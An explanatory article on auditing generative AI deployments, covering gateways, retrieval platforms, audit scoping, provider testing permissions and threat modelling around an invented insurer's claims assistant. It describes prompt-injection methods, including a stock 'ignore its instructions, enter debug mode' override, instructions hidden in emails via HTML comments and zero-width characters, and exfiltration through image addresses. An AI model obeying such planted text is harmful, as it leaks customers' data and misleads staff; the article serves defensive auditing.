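# Security audits of generative AI deployments: scope, threat models, findings and assurance

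## What is audited, and by whom

A security audit of a generative AI deployment is an independent examination of an application that an organisation runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that continues a text one fragment, or token, at a time. Most organisations rent the model from a provider and cannot inspect its internals. Their auditors usually cannot either, so they concentrate on what the organisation has built around the model: the page where staff type questions, the software that fetches documents, the keys that give access to the provider's service, and the records of inputs and outputs.

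*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reviews 198 publications on attacks and defences and argues that a security assessment should cover weaknesses in the whole LLM system. It defines this system as the model together with its interfaces, its databases and the modules that process input and output. In one of its cases, ChatGPT users' names, email addresses and payment addresses were exposed by a fault in an open-source component, without any involvement of the model.

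Corporate deployments differ a good deal, but many of them contain an LLM gateway, a retrieval platform, or both.

### How a request passes through a gateway

An LLM gateway is a server between an organisation's applications and its model providers. It holds the provider keys, routes requests, applies limits and keeps logs. Without one, each team holds its own provider key. In *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*, Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues (2026) describe the results in a large company: long-lived keys spread across applications, no central place to revoke them, and no reliable link between a call and the person who authorised it. They built PayPal's gateway, which by September 2026 served more than 12,000 developers and handled roughly 200 billion tokens a day across more than 100 models.

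The path of a request is much the same from one product to the next. LiteLLM's *Life of a Request*, part of the documentation of an open-source gateway, gives this order:

1. The application sends its request with an internal key, which LiteLLM calls a virtual key. The provider would not accept this key.
2. The gateway checks that the key is valid and within its budget. It looks in a fast cache, then in a database if the cache has no entry.
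3. It checks the limits on requests and tokens per minute for the whole server, the key, the user and the user's team.
4. A router chooses among the available copies of the requested model. If the call fails, it retries on another copy or falls back to a different model.
5. The gateway translates the request into the provider's format and sends it with the provider's key.
6. The answer returns to the application. Only afterwards, in the background, does the gateway record the cost and pass the event to its logging tools.

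PayPal's version has more checks. Before obtaining a provider credential, the gateway compares the caller's place in the company hierarchy with the rules for the requested model. It gives the same "not found" reply for forbidden models as for nonexistent ones, so callers cannot discover restricted models by guessing. If a use case involves sensitive data, the gateway also searches the prompt for personal and payment details, using fixed patterns and a detection model that PayPal hosts itself. It can then block the request, mask the details, or replace them with realistic substitutes and restore the originals in the answer. If the search cannot finish, the gateway does not send the request outside the company (it "fails closed"). If the service that collects metrics fails, traffic continues without it (it "fails open").

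The word "log" covers two kinds of record. A usage record holds the caller, the model, the token counts and the price, while a content log holds the text of the prompts and answers. PayPal keeps usage records in the proxy's access log, after finding that its earlier in-memory queue silently lost events when it filled up or a client disconnected early. Its metrics service derives figures from the message text without storing the text. LiteLLM's *Logging* describes a gateway that can send whole prompts and answers to outside tools such as Langfuse and Datadog, or to cloud storage. An administrator can turn off logging of the message text with one line of configuration and still track costs. Two companies running the same gateway software may therefore hold very different amounts of their employees' and customers' text.

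Sasidharan and colleagues acknowledge that centralization makes a gateway a high-value target, because it can obtain credentials for every provider. They argue that its security must match that of the most sensitive workload it serves.

### How a retrieval platform answers a question

A rented model was not trained on a company's internal documents. The company could retrain the model on them, but it is usually cheaper to look up the relevant passages when someone asks a question and include them in the prompt. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and the system that does it is a retrieval platform.

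*A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) divides retrieval-augmented generation into stages. The first three happen before anyone asks a question. Acquisition collects documents from sources such as a wiki, a shared drive or a mailbox. Preprocessing extracts the text and typically cuts it into passages. Indexing converts each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and stores it. Passages with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. When a question arrives, retrieval converts it into a vector in the same way and fetches the passages with the nearest vectors. In the last stage, generation, the platform puts the passages, the question and the developers' instructions in one prompt, and the model writes an answer from it. Some platforms also keep a memory of the conversation or let the model call tools.

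Nouyep and colleagues separate acquisition from preprocessing and indexing, though the three could be treated as one step if only function mattered. They do this because outsiders' documents enter at acquisition, while the other two steps work on what is already inside. They mark a trust boundary at acquisition, meaning a line where data passes between parts that deserve different degrees of trust, and another where the retrieved passages enter the prompt. After crossing the first boundary, a document may stay in the store for months until somebody asks a question that matches it.

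### An insurer's assistant

An insurer, invented for this example, has given its claims staff such an assistant. A claims handler might ask whether a household policy covers damage from a slow leak. The retrieval platform then searches the internal wiki, where employees write up policy terms and procedures, and the customers' correspondence, including emails and attachments. Only employees can edit the wiki, but anyone who knows the claims address can add to the correspondence.

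The platform assembles its prompt and sends it to the insurer's gateway, which holds keys for two model providers. The gateway forwards the prompt to one of them and logs every prompt in full. Each prompt includes retrieved passages, so the log has become an unintended second archive of customer correspondence, with extracts from letters, medical reports and repair invoices.

The answer appears on a chat page in the handler's browser. The page displays formatted text, and if an answer contains the web address of an image, the page loads it, which is useful when a wiki article includes a diagram. To load an image, the browser sends a request to the server named in the address, and the server receives the path and any parameters in the address. The insurer's page loads images from any address, inside or outside the company.

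### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

The insurer's platform sends the model a prompt containing text from the developers, a claims handler and customers. The model receives this text as what *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) calls "one flat token stream", and has to infer which parts carry authority.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which an outsider types a fragment of database language into a web form and the database executes it as a command. Developers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's values separately so that the database never executes a value as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns colleagues not to expect the same fix for prompt injection.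 An LLM has no separate channel for commands, since it predicts the next token from all the text so far. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection completely.

Model developers try to supply a boundary by wrapping each part of the prompt in role tags, which label it as coming from the system's developer, the user or a tool. They also train the model to give some roles precedence over others. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined whether the model's internal activity preserves these labels. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role tags and trained a simple classifier, or probe, to identify the tag around a passage from that activity. Because the words were the same each time, the probe could learn only from the tag's effect on the activity.

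They then applied the probe to an ordinary conversation about gardening, using the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. With correct tags, the probe gave the model's own reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with all tags removed and 85% when the researchers labelled the entire conversation as the user's words, so the way the text sounded outweighed the label. The probe's measurements also correlated with attack success. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the probe showed the least confusion about roles and 70% where it showed the most. A probe needs access to a model's internals, so an auditor cannot repeat the measurement on a rented model. But the result gives reason to doubt that wrapping customers' emails in a tag marked "data" would be enough to protect the insurer's system.

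### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. David C instead emphasises the developers who combine their own instructions with untrusted content and then treat the response as if a firm boundary separated the two. An auditor needs to consider both, because the attacker supplies the text but the organisation can change the developers' assumption.

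A prompt injection is direct if the attacker types it. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre gives the standard example of a chat user who tells the model to ignore its instructions, enter a "debug mode" and reveal its hidden rules. An injection is indirect if the model reads it in a document, a web page or a tool result. David C describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve the candidate for interview. The applicant has no access to that software, and the recruiter using it is honest and may never see the line.

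Attackers already use email in this way. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Barracuda analysed in October. Each message carried a password-protected attachment for the human recipient and hidden instructions for any assistant that summarised the inbox. Even if the recipient overlooked the email, the assistant might present it as urgent. Common hiding places included HTML comments, text made invisible by styling, encoded strings and zero-width characters. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

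How often such attacks work depends heavily on the model and the setting. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models on long tasks against 56 attack scenarios, in 41,824 runs. A substantial fraction of the attacks changed what the models did, and greater capability alone did not make a model more resistant. Training aimed at the problem does help. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 resisted injection better than the company's earlier models in every evaluation. Prompt injection again heads the OWASP LLM Top 10, a ranked list of risks in LLM applications, but recorded incidents remain fairly few, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (August 2026). The sensible course for an auditor is to assume that some injection will eventually succeed and ask what the rest of the system would then allow. David C gives designers similar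 advice. He compares the LLM to a deputy whom outsiders can always confuse, and recommends ordinary, predictable software controls on what the model may do.

### Five kinds of independent review

Several professions offer to examine a system like the insurer's, and all of them may call the result an audit. They answer different questions.

| Review | Question | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|
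| Penetration test | Can an attacker with a given starting position get in, and how far? | Security testers working on the running system |
| Source-code audit | Which weaknesses does the code contain, including any that nobody has reached from outside? | Security engineers with access to code and configuration |
| AI red-team exercise | Can people make the AI application do what its owner forbids? | Specialists in manipulating models |
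| Attestation | Do the stated controls meet stated criteria? | An independent accountant, who signs an opinion |
| Certification | Does the way the organisation manages a subject, such as security, conform to a published standard? | A certification body, which issues a certificate |

Suppose the insurer has a rule that only three administrators may read the prompt log. A code auditor would read the code that enforces the rule and look for a way to bypass it. A penetration tester would sign in as an ordinary claims handler and try to open the log. The accountant would ask who has access, then sample the records to see whether someone approved each grant. The certification body would check whether the insurer had assessed the risk, given the rule an owner and set a date for reviewing it. A red team might ignore the rule, because the assistant does not search the log, and instead test how a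 customer's email can change the assistant's answers.

Red-teaming, the least settled of these terms, can mean an attack on a model in general or on one company's application. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a prominent example of the first kind, a recurring public competition that the security company Gray Swan runs with the UK AI Security Institute and several model developers. Participants look for indirect injections that make leading models do irreversible harm, such as destroying data or making unintended payments. The insurer can learn from the competition which models resist these attacks better. But no participant has attacked the insurer's own combination of mailbox, prompt and chat page, so it has to hire its own team to test that.

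Similarly, a supplier's paperwork doesn't cover how a customer sets up the product. LiteLLM offers customers a SOC 2 Type II report, which attests to the vendor's own controls, but the insurer could still install the gateway with full prompt logging and an administrator password shared widely within the IT department. Finding these problems takes technical work, for which a security firm will often combine penetration testing, code review and red-teaming in a single engagement. Separate bodies normally handle attestation and certification, because an accountant or certifier who had designed the controls would be judging their own work.

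## Agreeing the scope of an audit

Before testing begins, the security firm and its client write down what the testers will examine and how. The scope statement lists which parts of the system are included and which are excluded. The signed rules of engagement set out the targets, permitted methods, dates, accounts, contacts and exclusions. The final report covers only the parts in scope, so a reader who does not know the exclusions can easily assume that an untested part was tested and found clean. OWASP's *Assessment and Certification* therefore calls for reports to define the scope and note every exclusion.

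### Drawing the boundary

A good way to start is to identify the worst outcome for the client. In *Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing* (2024), the assessment firm Schellman advises clients to do this and then work with the testers to simulate that outcome. For the insurer, it would probably be a customer's medical report reaching a stranger. Its staff can trace such a report from the claims mailbox through the document store, the prompt and the gateway's log to the model provider and the handler's browser. Each of these places is a candidate for the scope, including the log, which few people would name as part of an AI assistant.

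*How We Test AI* (Damiris, 2026) describes a similar exercise at the security firm Anvil Secure. Before testing, the firm records the model's provider, family and version, the places where outside content enters, the sensitive data within reach, and everything the system can read, write or trigger. It derives its test cases from this record.

Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests, sizes a web test by the number of user roles and interactive pages, and defines a role as a group of users with specific permissions. The number of roles can mislead on a retrieval platform, because two claims handlers may have the same role while one works on household claims and the other on injuries. The important test is whether the first can get at the second's documents. The insurer should supply accounts with different document permissions, even if its software labels them all "handler".

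The scope should state who can add to each document source. OWASP's *AI security testing* treats retrieval as a second input channel with its own authorisation to check, and recommends testing injection separately on each channel that carries outside text. If the model can call tools, it also recommends sending crafted calls directly to the tool's access check, to test whether the check works without relying on the model. The insurer's assistant only reads and answers, so this test can wait until somebody connects the assistant to the payment system.

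The ordinary software around the model belongs in scope too. According to its *AI Security Testing*, the consultancy Kroll conducts every LLM assessment as part of a web application penetration test so that testers also find flaws in the other components. Vectra AI's *LLM security* counted ten entries for components of LLM systems among the 1,675 in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in August 2026. Six of the ten concern a single agent-building tool, so the count does not indicate how common such attacks are, but it does show that attackers exploit conventional flaws in these systems.

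### What stays with the provider and the cloud host

The insurer cannot authorise an attack on its model providers' servers, and audit firms do not offer such attacks. Damiris limits its work to the customer's model configuration and software, and Appsecco's *LLM Integration Security Testing* also excludes the provider's infrastructure.

How much the customer has to secure depends on what it rents. Microsoft divides an AI application into three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application that assembles prompts and connects data, and how people use it. A company that buys a finished assistant leaves most of the first two layers to the supplier. The insurer built its own application on rented models, so it has to secure that application. Microsoft holds customers responsible for identity and access under every arrangement. Schellman adds that even customers of an established provider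 must protect the keys, handle the model's output safely, and monitor use so that nobody runs up a large bill.

A single incident can involve several parties. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the industry coalition CoSAI, aims to name exactly one accountable party for each component. In its example, a prompt injection makes a customer chatbot reveal personal data from a database. The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses. The cloud platform provider is accountable for the isolation that limits the damage. The application developer is accountable for the access controls that should have stopped the chatbot from reaching the data. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is accountable for classifying the data and deciding what the chatbot could access.

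The insurer's auditor can attack the access controls but has to rely largely on documents to assess the cloud platform's isolation. The model's behaviour inside the insurer's application is still in scope, because the insurer decided what the model would read and where its output would go. It is better to exclude systems by name, because excluding "third-party services" might remove a hosted gateway or vector store from scope along with the model providers.

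### What the auditor may see

Testers given only outside access start where a stranger would. The vendor djinn six sells tests like this, which use only the endpoints that the client exposes and need no customer data. The client hands over nothing confidential, but the arrangement would work badly for the insurer because a stranger cannot open the chat page and can only write to the claims address. Testers could send a hostile email, but they would learn nothing unless the attack happened to trigger a request to their own server.

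Test accounts let testers see both ends, and source code helps them explain what they see. Appsecco usually asks for read-only code access and a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, and enters production only with explicit approval. In one of its sample findings, a similarity search can return documents from another customer or project when a query uses unusual filters. Someone reading the code can notice that a check is missing, while testers using only a chat page might ask hundreds of questions without finding the combination that exposes the flaw.

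One of the usual tests is to try to extract the system prompt, the developers' standing instructions to the model. This test is more reliable if the client gives the testers the prompt, though a client might prefer to withhold it because they will be trying to extract it. A model may invent instructions when asked for them, and testers who have the real text can check whether the model has revealed it or made something up.

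Kroll asks the client's developers to complete a survey about the parts of the system that testers cannot reach. This is better than leaving those parts out, though developers may describe the system they meant to build rather than the one they built.

### Permission from the provider

Permission to test is usually easier to get from the cloud host. Microsoft has not required advance approval for penetration tests on Azure since 2017, but an outside firm needs explicit written authorisation from the customer who owns the resources. AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting* also allows customers to test their own infrastructure on listed services without approval. The rules can vary by region. Azure China, for example, expects a request at least seven days ahead.

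Model providers' own terms cover the attacks themselves. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits bypassing the guardrails of its products, "e.g., jailbreaking or prompt injection", without prior authorisation. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its safety rules.) The policy also permits security testing on systems that the user owns or has authority to test. An auditor who plants an instruction in an email to the insurer's assistant could argue that the target is the insurer's application and not Anthropic's product. It would be wiser to settle the point before the test, since the provider might otherwise suspend access. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) does not protect the auditor either, because it excludes adversarial testing of models.

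OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing safeguards, but do not define either. Yet OpenAI's *Red teaming*, a guide for developers, encourages adversarial tests of applications before deployment, as long as the customer owns the assets or has authority to test them. OpenAI therefore probably did not intend the ban to cover audits like the insurer's, but that inference is a weak basis for sending two weeks of attack traffic. Microsoft, by contrast, explicitly encourages testers to try to bypass system-prompt restrictions within their own part of its cloud. The same attack may therefore need different permission depending on where the client rents the model.

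A hosted gateway adds another party that may need to approve the tests. OpenRouter's *Red Teaming* forbids red-team tests without approval. Approval generally takes five business days and requires a list of models, providers, techniques and dates. Unapproved tests can get the whole account banned. Safety filters may flag a prompt in transit even if the customer has arranged for it not to be stored.

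The insurer runs its own gateway, but it uses models from two providers and needs both to agree to the test. If only the first provider agrees and its model fails during the test, the gateway could redirect hostile prompts to the second provider, which has not agreed to receive them.

### Rules for the test itself

A provider may update a model without changing its name, so an attack that fails on Monday might succeed on Thursday even though nobody has changed the application. The rules for the audit should require a dated model version where the provider offers one, keep the system prompt and retrieval settings fixed, and require the gateway's fallback to other models to be switched off. If that is impossible, the testers should record which model gave each answer. The results apply to the version tested, so they become less informative after an upgrade.

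**Spending.** Testing a model involves a lot of repetition. Two hundred attacks tried twenty times each take 4,000 calls. At 6,000 tokens per prompt, mostly retrieved passages, that is 24 million tokens. The scoping questions in HackerOne's *H1 LLM Application Pentest* cover rate limits at the application, the gateway and the provider. A separate key with its own budget keeps the testers from using up the claims department's allowance. Microsoft's cloud rules prohibit denial-of-service testing, so testers there have to demonstrate a missing limit with a modest number of requests.

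**Planted documents.** Testing a retrieval platform means putting hostile documents into its store. In production, a claims handler's question might retrieve one and set off the attack on a real claim, so it is safer to test on a staging copy filled with invented claims. Each planted document should contain a unique marker and appear on a shared list, because someone has to delete it afterwards from both the mailbox and the index, where its passages would otherwise remain. Any outside server that an attack contacts should belong to the testers.

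A tester who gets into the insurer's gateway log can prove it by finding a marked test prompt, without reading the customer correspondence there. Microsoft tells testers who accidentally access other people's data to stop immediately, notify the company, delete the data and share none of it. The insurer can adopt the same rule, and should also state whether testers may put its data into their own AI tools.

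### What four firms sell

Published service descriptions are evidence of what clients can buy, but not of how well those services work. The table compares three firms already mentioned with Trail of Bits, which describes its services in *AI/ML Security and Safety*.

| Firm | What the client can choose | What the firm asks for or delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Cobalt's *AI/LLM Methodologies* | Prompt injection only; an LLM application without retrieval; an LLM application with retrieval | An automated report at the first level; for retrieval, the client supplies diagrams of document ingestion and access control |
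| HackerOne | An add-on to an ordinary penetration test, or a standalone LLM test | Findings with severity, steps to reproduce them and advice; optional retest |
| Anvil Secure, as Damiris describes it | An assessment tailored to the client's architecture | A threat model before testing; remediation advice that fits the architecture |
| Trail of Bits | Reviews of models, pipelines, hardware and deployed agents | Findings, a maturity review, exploit code, code-scanning rules and a retest |

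Cobalt recommends its first level for simple chatbots. Only at the retrieval level does it promise to test for hostile text in stored documents and check whether users can retrieve documents they have no right to read. If the insurer bought the cheapest level, the test would be named after the insurer's main risk but might not cover the mailbox that risk comes from.

HackerOne's add-on suits chat features within an existing product, and the claims assistant could look like one. But the add-on's list omits poisoned data and weaknesses in vector stores, and HackerOne recommends the standalone test for applications that have such a store. The buyer has to consider more than how small the feature looks on screen when choosing between the two.

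The names of the services are also unreliable. HackerOne puts prompt injection and data leakage under penetration testing, which follows a structured checklist. In its red-teaming service, a more varied group of researchers looks for bias, harmful output and breaches of guidelines. OpenRouter, however, counts prompt injection as red-teaming, and Schellman uses "penetration testing" and "red-teaming" for the same exercise. An order for "AI red-teaming" could therefore leave out the attack that most worries the insurer, unless the scope names the attacks to be tested.

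Trail of Bits puts more emphasis on what the client keeps after the audit. Its code-scanning rules let the client's engineers search automatically for the same mistake in later versions. The firm also compares itself with a "status quo" in which competitors only "sometimes" supply runnable exploits and retests. Trail of Bits has a commercial interest in that comparison, and both Cobalt and HackerOne advertise retests. Advice on root causes is not unusual either. TrustedSec's *Large Language Model (LLM) Assessment*, for example, includes it as "strategic recommendations".

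HackerOne advertises 89 test cases in 12 areas, which indicates how broad its checklist is. A buyer would learn more from the share of known flaws its testers find in a typical engagement, but neither HackerOne nor Cobalt gives this figure in its service description.

### A one-page scope for the insurer

The figures below are illustrative.

| Item | Agreed terms |
|---|---|
| Aim | Establish whether an outsider, or a handler without permission, can obtain customer data through the assistant or change its answers |
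| In scope | Chat page, including images and links; import of email and wiki pages; document store, retrieval and prompt assembly; gateway, its admin interface, keys and prompt log |
| Out of scope | Infrastructure of the two model providers and the cloud host; payment system; denial of service; phishing of staff |
| Environment | Staging copy with invented claims; read-only comparison with production settings |
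| Starting positions | Outside email sender with no account; two handlers with different claims; one wiki editor; one gateway administrator |
| Auditor's access | Source code, gateway configuration, system prompt and architecture diagrams, all read-only |
| Planted documents | Up to 50 marked emails and 10 wiki pages; the insurer deletes them and their index entries |
| Models | Dated versions of both; fallback off; prompts and retrieval settings frozen |
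| Permission | Written answers from both model providers before the first day |
| Spending | Separate keys; a cap of €2,000 |
| Real customer data | Stop, report within one hour, delete; none in the report |
| Time and contacts | Two testers for ten working days; a named manager who can halt the test |
| Reporting | List every exclusion, who requested it, and any planned test that the testers did not finish |

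If the insurer excludes the import of email because another department runs the mailbox, the testers lose the only starting position on the list that is open to an outsider. From the chat page or the wiki, they might still persuade the assistant to write an image address containing details of a claim, which the browser then sends to an outside server. But both attacks need an employee's account, so the finding looks less serious. With the mailbox in scope, the testers can put the same instruction in a customer's email and wait for a handler to ask the assistant an ordinary question. The same fault in the chat page then sends the details to an outsider.

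Excluding the gateway's admin interface could be just as harmful. The testers might correctly report that the gateway rejects invalid keys and enforces its limits, but miss that the IT department shares one administrator password, which could let dozens of people open the prompt log and read customers' medical details.

### Short tests and longer reviews

One Cobalt credit covers eight hours of testing, according to Cobalt's *Plan and Scope the Pentest*. Trail of Bits lists four weeks of effort for a public 2023 review of YOLOv7, an image-recognition model, and two weeks for one of SafeTensors, a file format for models. At forty hours a week, these reviews would take twenty and ten credits respectively. Neither project was a deployed assistant, so the comparison is only a rough guide to scale.

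Short tests have advantages. Cobalt can start some within one to three business days, and the client knows the cost beforehand and can afford to repeat them whenever it changes a model or a prompt. They suit a simple chatbot that has no access to private documents.

A short external test would be poor value for the insurer. Kroll's *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* reports that the firm's AI assessments frequently find prompt injection, so a test that stops at this finding would tell the insurer little it could not have assumed. The insurer needs to know what a successful injection can reach. That depends on document permissions, the chat page and the gateway's settings, which testers can examine much faster if they have the code. They also need to test the running system, because they can't tell from the code how the model will respond to a hostile email.

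Appsecco's service combines a fixed scope with access to code. If the insurer could pay for only one week of testing, it would do better to give the testers code and accounts for the email import, the permission checks, the chat page and the prompt log than to have them test the whole system from outside.

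## Building the threat model from a data-flow diagram

Once the scope is agreed, the insurer's testers have ten working days to test a system that could fail in hundreds of ways. They decide what to try by building a threat model, a structured account of what needs protecting, who might attack it, by which paths, and with what result. The usual method is to list the assets and attackers, draw how data moves, mark the trust boundaries, check each part of the drawing against a list of known threats, rank the threats found, and turn the most serious into tests.

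### Assets and attackers

An asset is anything whose loss or corruption would hurt the insurer or its customers. The customers' correspondence is the most obvious, especially the medical reports. The assistant's answers are also an asset, because a false answer might lead a handler to refuse a valid claim. So are the provider keys, which a thief could use at the insurer's expense.

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) begins its analysis of a healthcare assistant with three possible attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking patient records, and disrupting access to the system. The insurer's equivalents are a changed claims decision, a leaked file and an outage. Starting from goals like these helps testers avoid spending days on clever prompts that cause no harm.

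Most of the attackers come from the starting positions in the scope, and describing what each can read and write is more useful than guessing at motives. An outside sender can write to the mailbox but can't see the assistant's answers, which a claims handler can see, though the handler has permission to read only some claims. A wiki editor can write text that the assistant may show to every handler, and a gateway administrator can read the prompt log. The threat model should also include employees of the model providers, whom no test account can imitate.

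### Drawing the diagram

A data-flow diagram is a drawing of a system as outside parties, processes, data stores and the flows between them.

| Element | In the insurer's system |
|---|---|
| External entities | Customers, claims handlers, wiki editors, gateway administrators, the two model providers |
| Processes | Email and wiki import, indexing, retrieval and prompt assembly, the gateway, the chat page |
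| Data stores | Document store, vector index, answer cache, prompt log |
| Data flows | For example, an email entering the document store or a prompt leaving for a provider |

The insurer's developers could sketch most of this in an hour. Suppose the testers then compare the sketch with the code and configuration and find two things missing. The first is a cache where the gateway keeps recent answers to save money. The second is a connection between the retrieval platform and one of the two providers. To build its index, the platform sends every passage to that provider's embedding model, which turns text into vectors (embeddings). It calls the model directly with its own key because the developers built the index before the company had a gateway.

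The second omission matters a great deal because the provider has received the whole mailbox, passage by passage, while the gateway's log shows only the extracts that handlers' questions bring up. The gateway's limits do not apply to the rest of this traffic either. The agreed scope does not mention the connection that carries it, so the testers should ask the insurer to add it.

A diagram alone can leave out too much. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which written descriptions of the system and its threats were sometimes more useful than diagrams for checking whether an analysis was complete. A written note on what each flow carries and who can read it is therefore worth adding.

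### Trust boundaries and the insurer's flows

Trust boundaries in conventional software mostly follow networks and user accounts, but a retrieval platform also has one inside its prompt. Nagaraja and Bahsi mark eight boundaries in their healthcare assistant and treat every data flow that crosses one as a possible attack route. The table applies the same approach to the insurer.

| Flow | Data carried | Boundary crossed | Who can read it | What could go wrong |
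|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer email to document store | Letters, medical reports, invoices | Outsider to insurer | Handlers with permission | The sender plants instructions for the model |
| Passages to embedding service | The whole archive, in pieces | Insurer to provider | Provider | Nobody monitors the traffic; the separate key leaks |
| Embeddings to vector index | Vectors, often with the original text | Application to database | Database administrators | Someone copies the index and recovers private text |
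| Retrieved passages to prompt | Extracts from emails and the wiki | Untrusted text to instructions | Model | The model obeys a passage, or uses one the handler may not read |
| Prompt to provider through gateway | Instructions, question, passages | Insurer to provider | Gateway software, provider | A fallback sends the prompt to a provider with weaker terms |
| Prompt to gateway log | The same text | Claims department to IT | Anyone with the administrator password | IT staff read medical details |
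| Answer to cache | Question and answer | One handler to another | Anyone whose question matches | An answer about a restricted claim reaches the wrong handler |
| Prompt to provider's storage | Prompts and answers | Insurer's control to provider's | Provider staff, as its terms allow | The copy survives after the insurer deletes its own |
| Answer to chat page | Formatted text, image addresses | Model to browser to any server | Handler; owner of the server | Claim details leave in an image address |

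### What logs, caches and providers keep

Three of these flows create copies that the document store's permissions do not protect. If a customer asks the insurer to erase her data, staff may delete her emails but forget the extracts in the gateway's log or in any copy of the log that an outside monitoring tool holds.

The insurer could stop logging message text, but it would then struggle to find out which email was used to attack the assistant. A reasonable compromise is to keep the text briefly in a separate store that only incident investigators can open, and to keep the usage records for longer.

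The risk from a cache depends on how it matches requests. An exact cache returns a stored answer only when the new prompt is identical, including the retrieved passages. If the platform checks permissions before it retrieves passages, any handler who gets the stored answer was already allowed to read them. A semantic cache returns a stored answer to any question of similar meaning. If it compares only the questions, a household handler might receive an answer that the model wrote from an injury file. Developers can prevent this by making the cache match the user's permissions as well as the question. A semantic cache could also keep returning an answer distorted by a hostile email after the insurer has deleted the email. Because cached answers arrive faster, an employee who times the replies might learn that somebody has already asked about a particular claim.

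Providers may keep prompts to investigate abuse, to support features such as stored conversations, or to train models if the contract allows it. A promise not to train on customer data still permits the first two uses. Auditors can read the contract and check the account settings, but they cannot search a provider's servers to confirm a deletion. They should check the embedding service separately, since its terms may differ from those of the chat model.

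### STRIDE, LINDDUN and ATLAS

The analyst checks each element of the diagram against a list of threats. The most common list is Microsoft's STRIDE, named after the initials of its six categories.

| Category | Meaning | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | A sender forges a doctor's address on a medical report |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | An intruder alters a wiki page about flood cover |
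| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | Administrators share a password, so no record shows who opened the log |
| Information disclosure | Revealing data to the wrong person | A household handler sees an injury file |
| Denial of service | Making the system unavailable | Enormous attachments use up the month's model budget |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one should not have | A customer's email directs the assistant as if a developer had written it |

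Analysts usually check a process for all six threats, a data store or flow for tampering, disclosure and denial of service, and an external entity for spoofing and repudiation. Prompt injection is hard to classify because it counts as tampering if one considers the prompt, and as elevation of privilege if one considers the authority the attacker gains. An analyst who had never heard of the attack would not think of it from either heading.

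LINDDUN is the privacy counterpart of STRIDE, with seven threat categories: linking, identifying, non-repudiation, detecting, data disclosure, unawareness and non-compliance. Linking means connecting records about the same person. Detecting means learning that a record exists, as the employee timing the cache might. An example of unawareness is a customer who does not know that her medical report goes to a model provider.

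STRIDE treats a person's ability to deny an action as a threat, whereas LINDDUN treats their inability to deny it as one. The insurer's log makes employees accountable, but it also preserves every question they type, including any about their own illnesses. Someone has to decide how much of that record the insurer needs.

LINDDUN does not cover attacks on models such as membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a person's record was in the training data. PriMod4AI, a newer privacy method, adds a second catalogue of such attacks. It retrieves entries from both catalogues that match parts of a data-flow diagram, then has a language model propose and explain the threats. An analyst still has to check the proposals against the real system. The insurer does not train its own model, so the LINDDUN catalogue would be more useful to it.

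MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. It groups techniques, such as prompt injection, under the tactics they serve, such as gaining initial access or stealing data. An analyst can use STRIDE to notice that the mailbox is exposed, then look in ATLAS for known ways to exploit it.

### The OWASP LLM Top 10 and how OWASP ranked it

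The OWASP LLM Top 10 is shorter than ATLAS and more specific to language-model applications than STRIDE. The 2026 edition covers models used as components of an application, and OWASP has a companion list for agents that act on their own.

| 2026 rank | Category | 2025 rank | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | A customer's email changes the assistant's answer |
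| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | A handler learns the details of a restricted claim |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | A future version approves payments without a human check |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | A compromised software package steals the provider keys |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | False documents in the store distort many answers |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | An attacker runs up a large model bill |
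| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | The assistant invents a policy exclusion |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7, as "system prompt leakage" | A user extracts the developers' instructions |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | A search returns passages from another handler's claims |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | The chat page loads an attacker's image address |

Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. For 2026, the project also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. According to ReversingLabs, the project built classifiers to read the records, and 6,639 contained enough detail to sort. The practitioners' vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter, because the project's leaders did not want a single noisy year of data to override their vote.

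Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that misinformation ranked near the bottom among practitioners but near the top in the incident data, the largest gap between the two sources. Both supported excessive agency's rise in the ranking.

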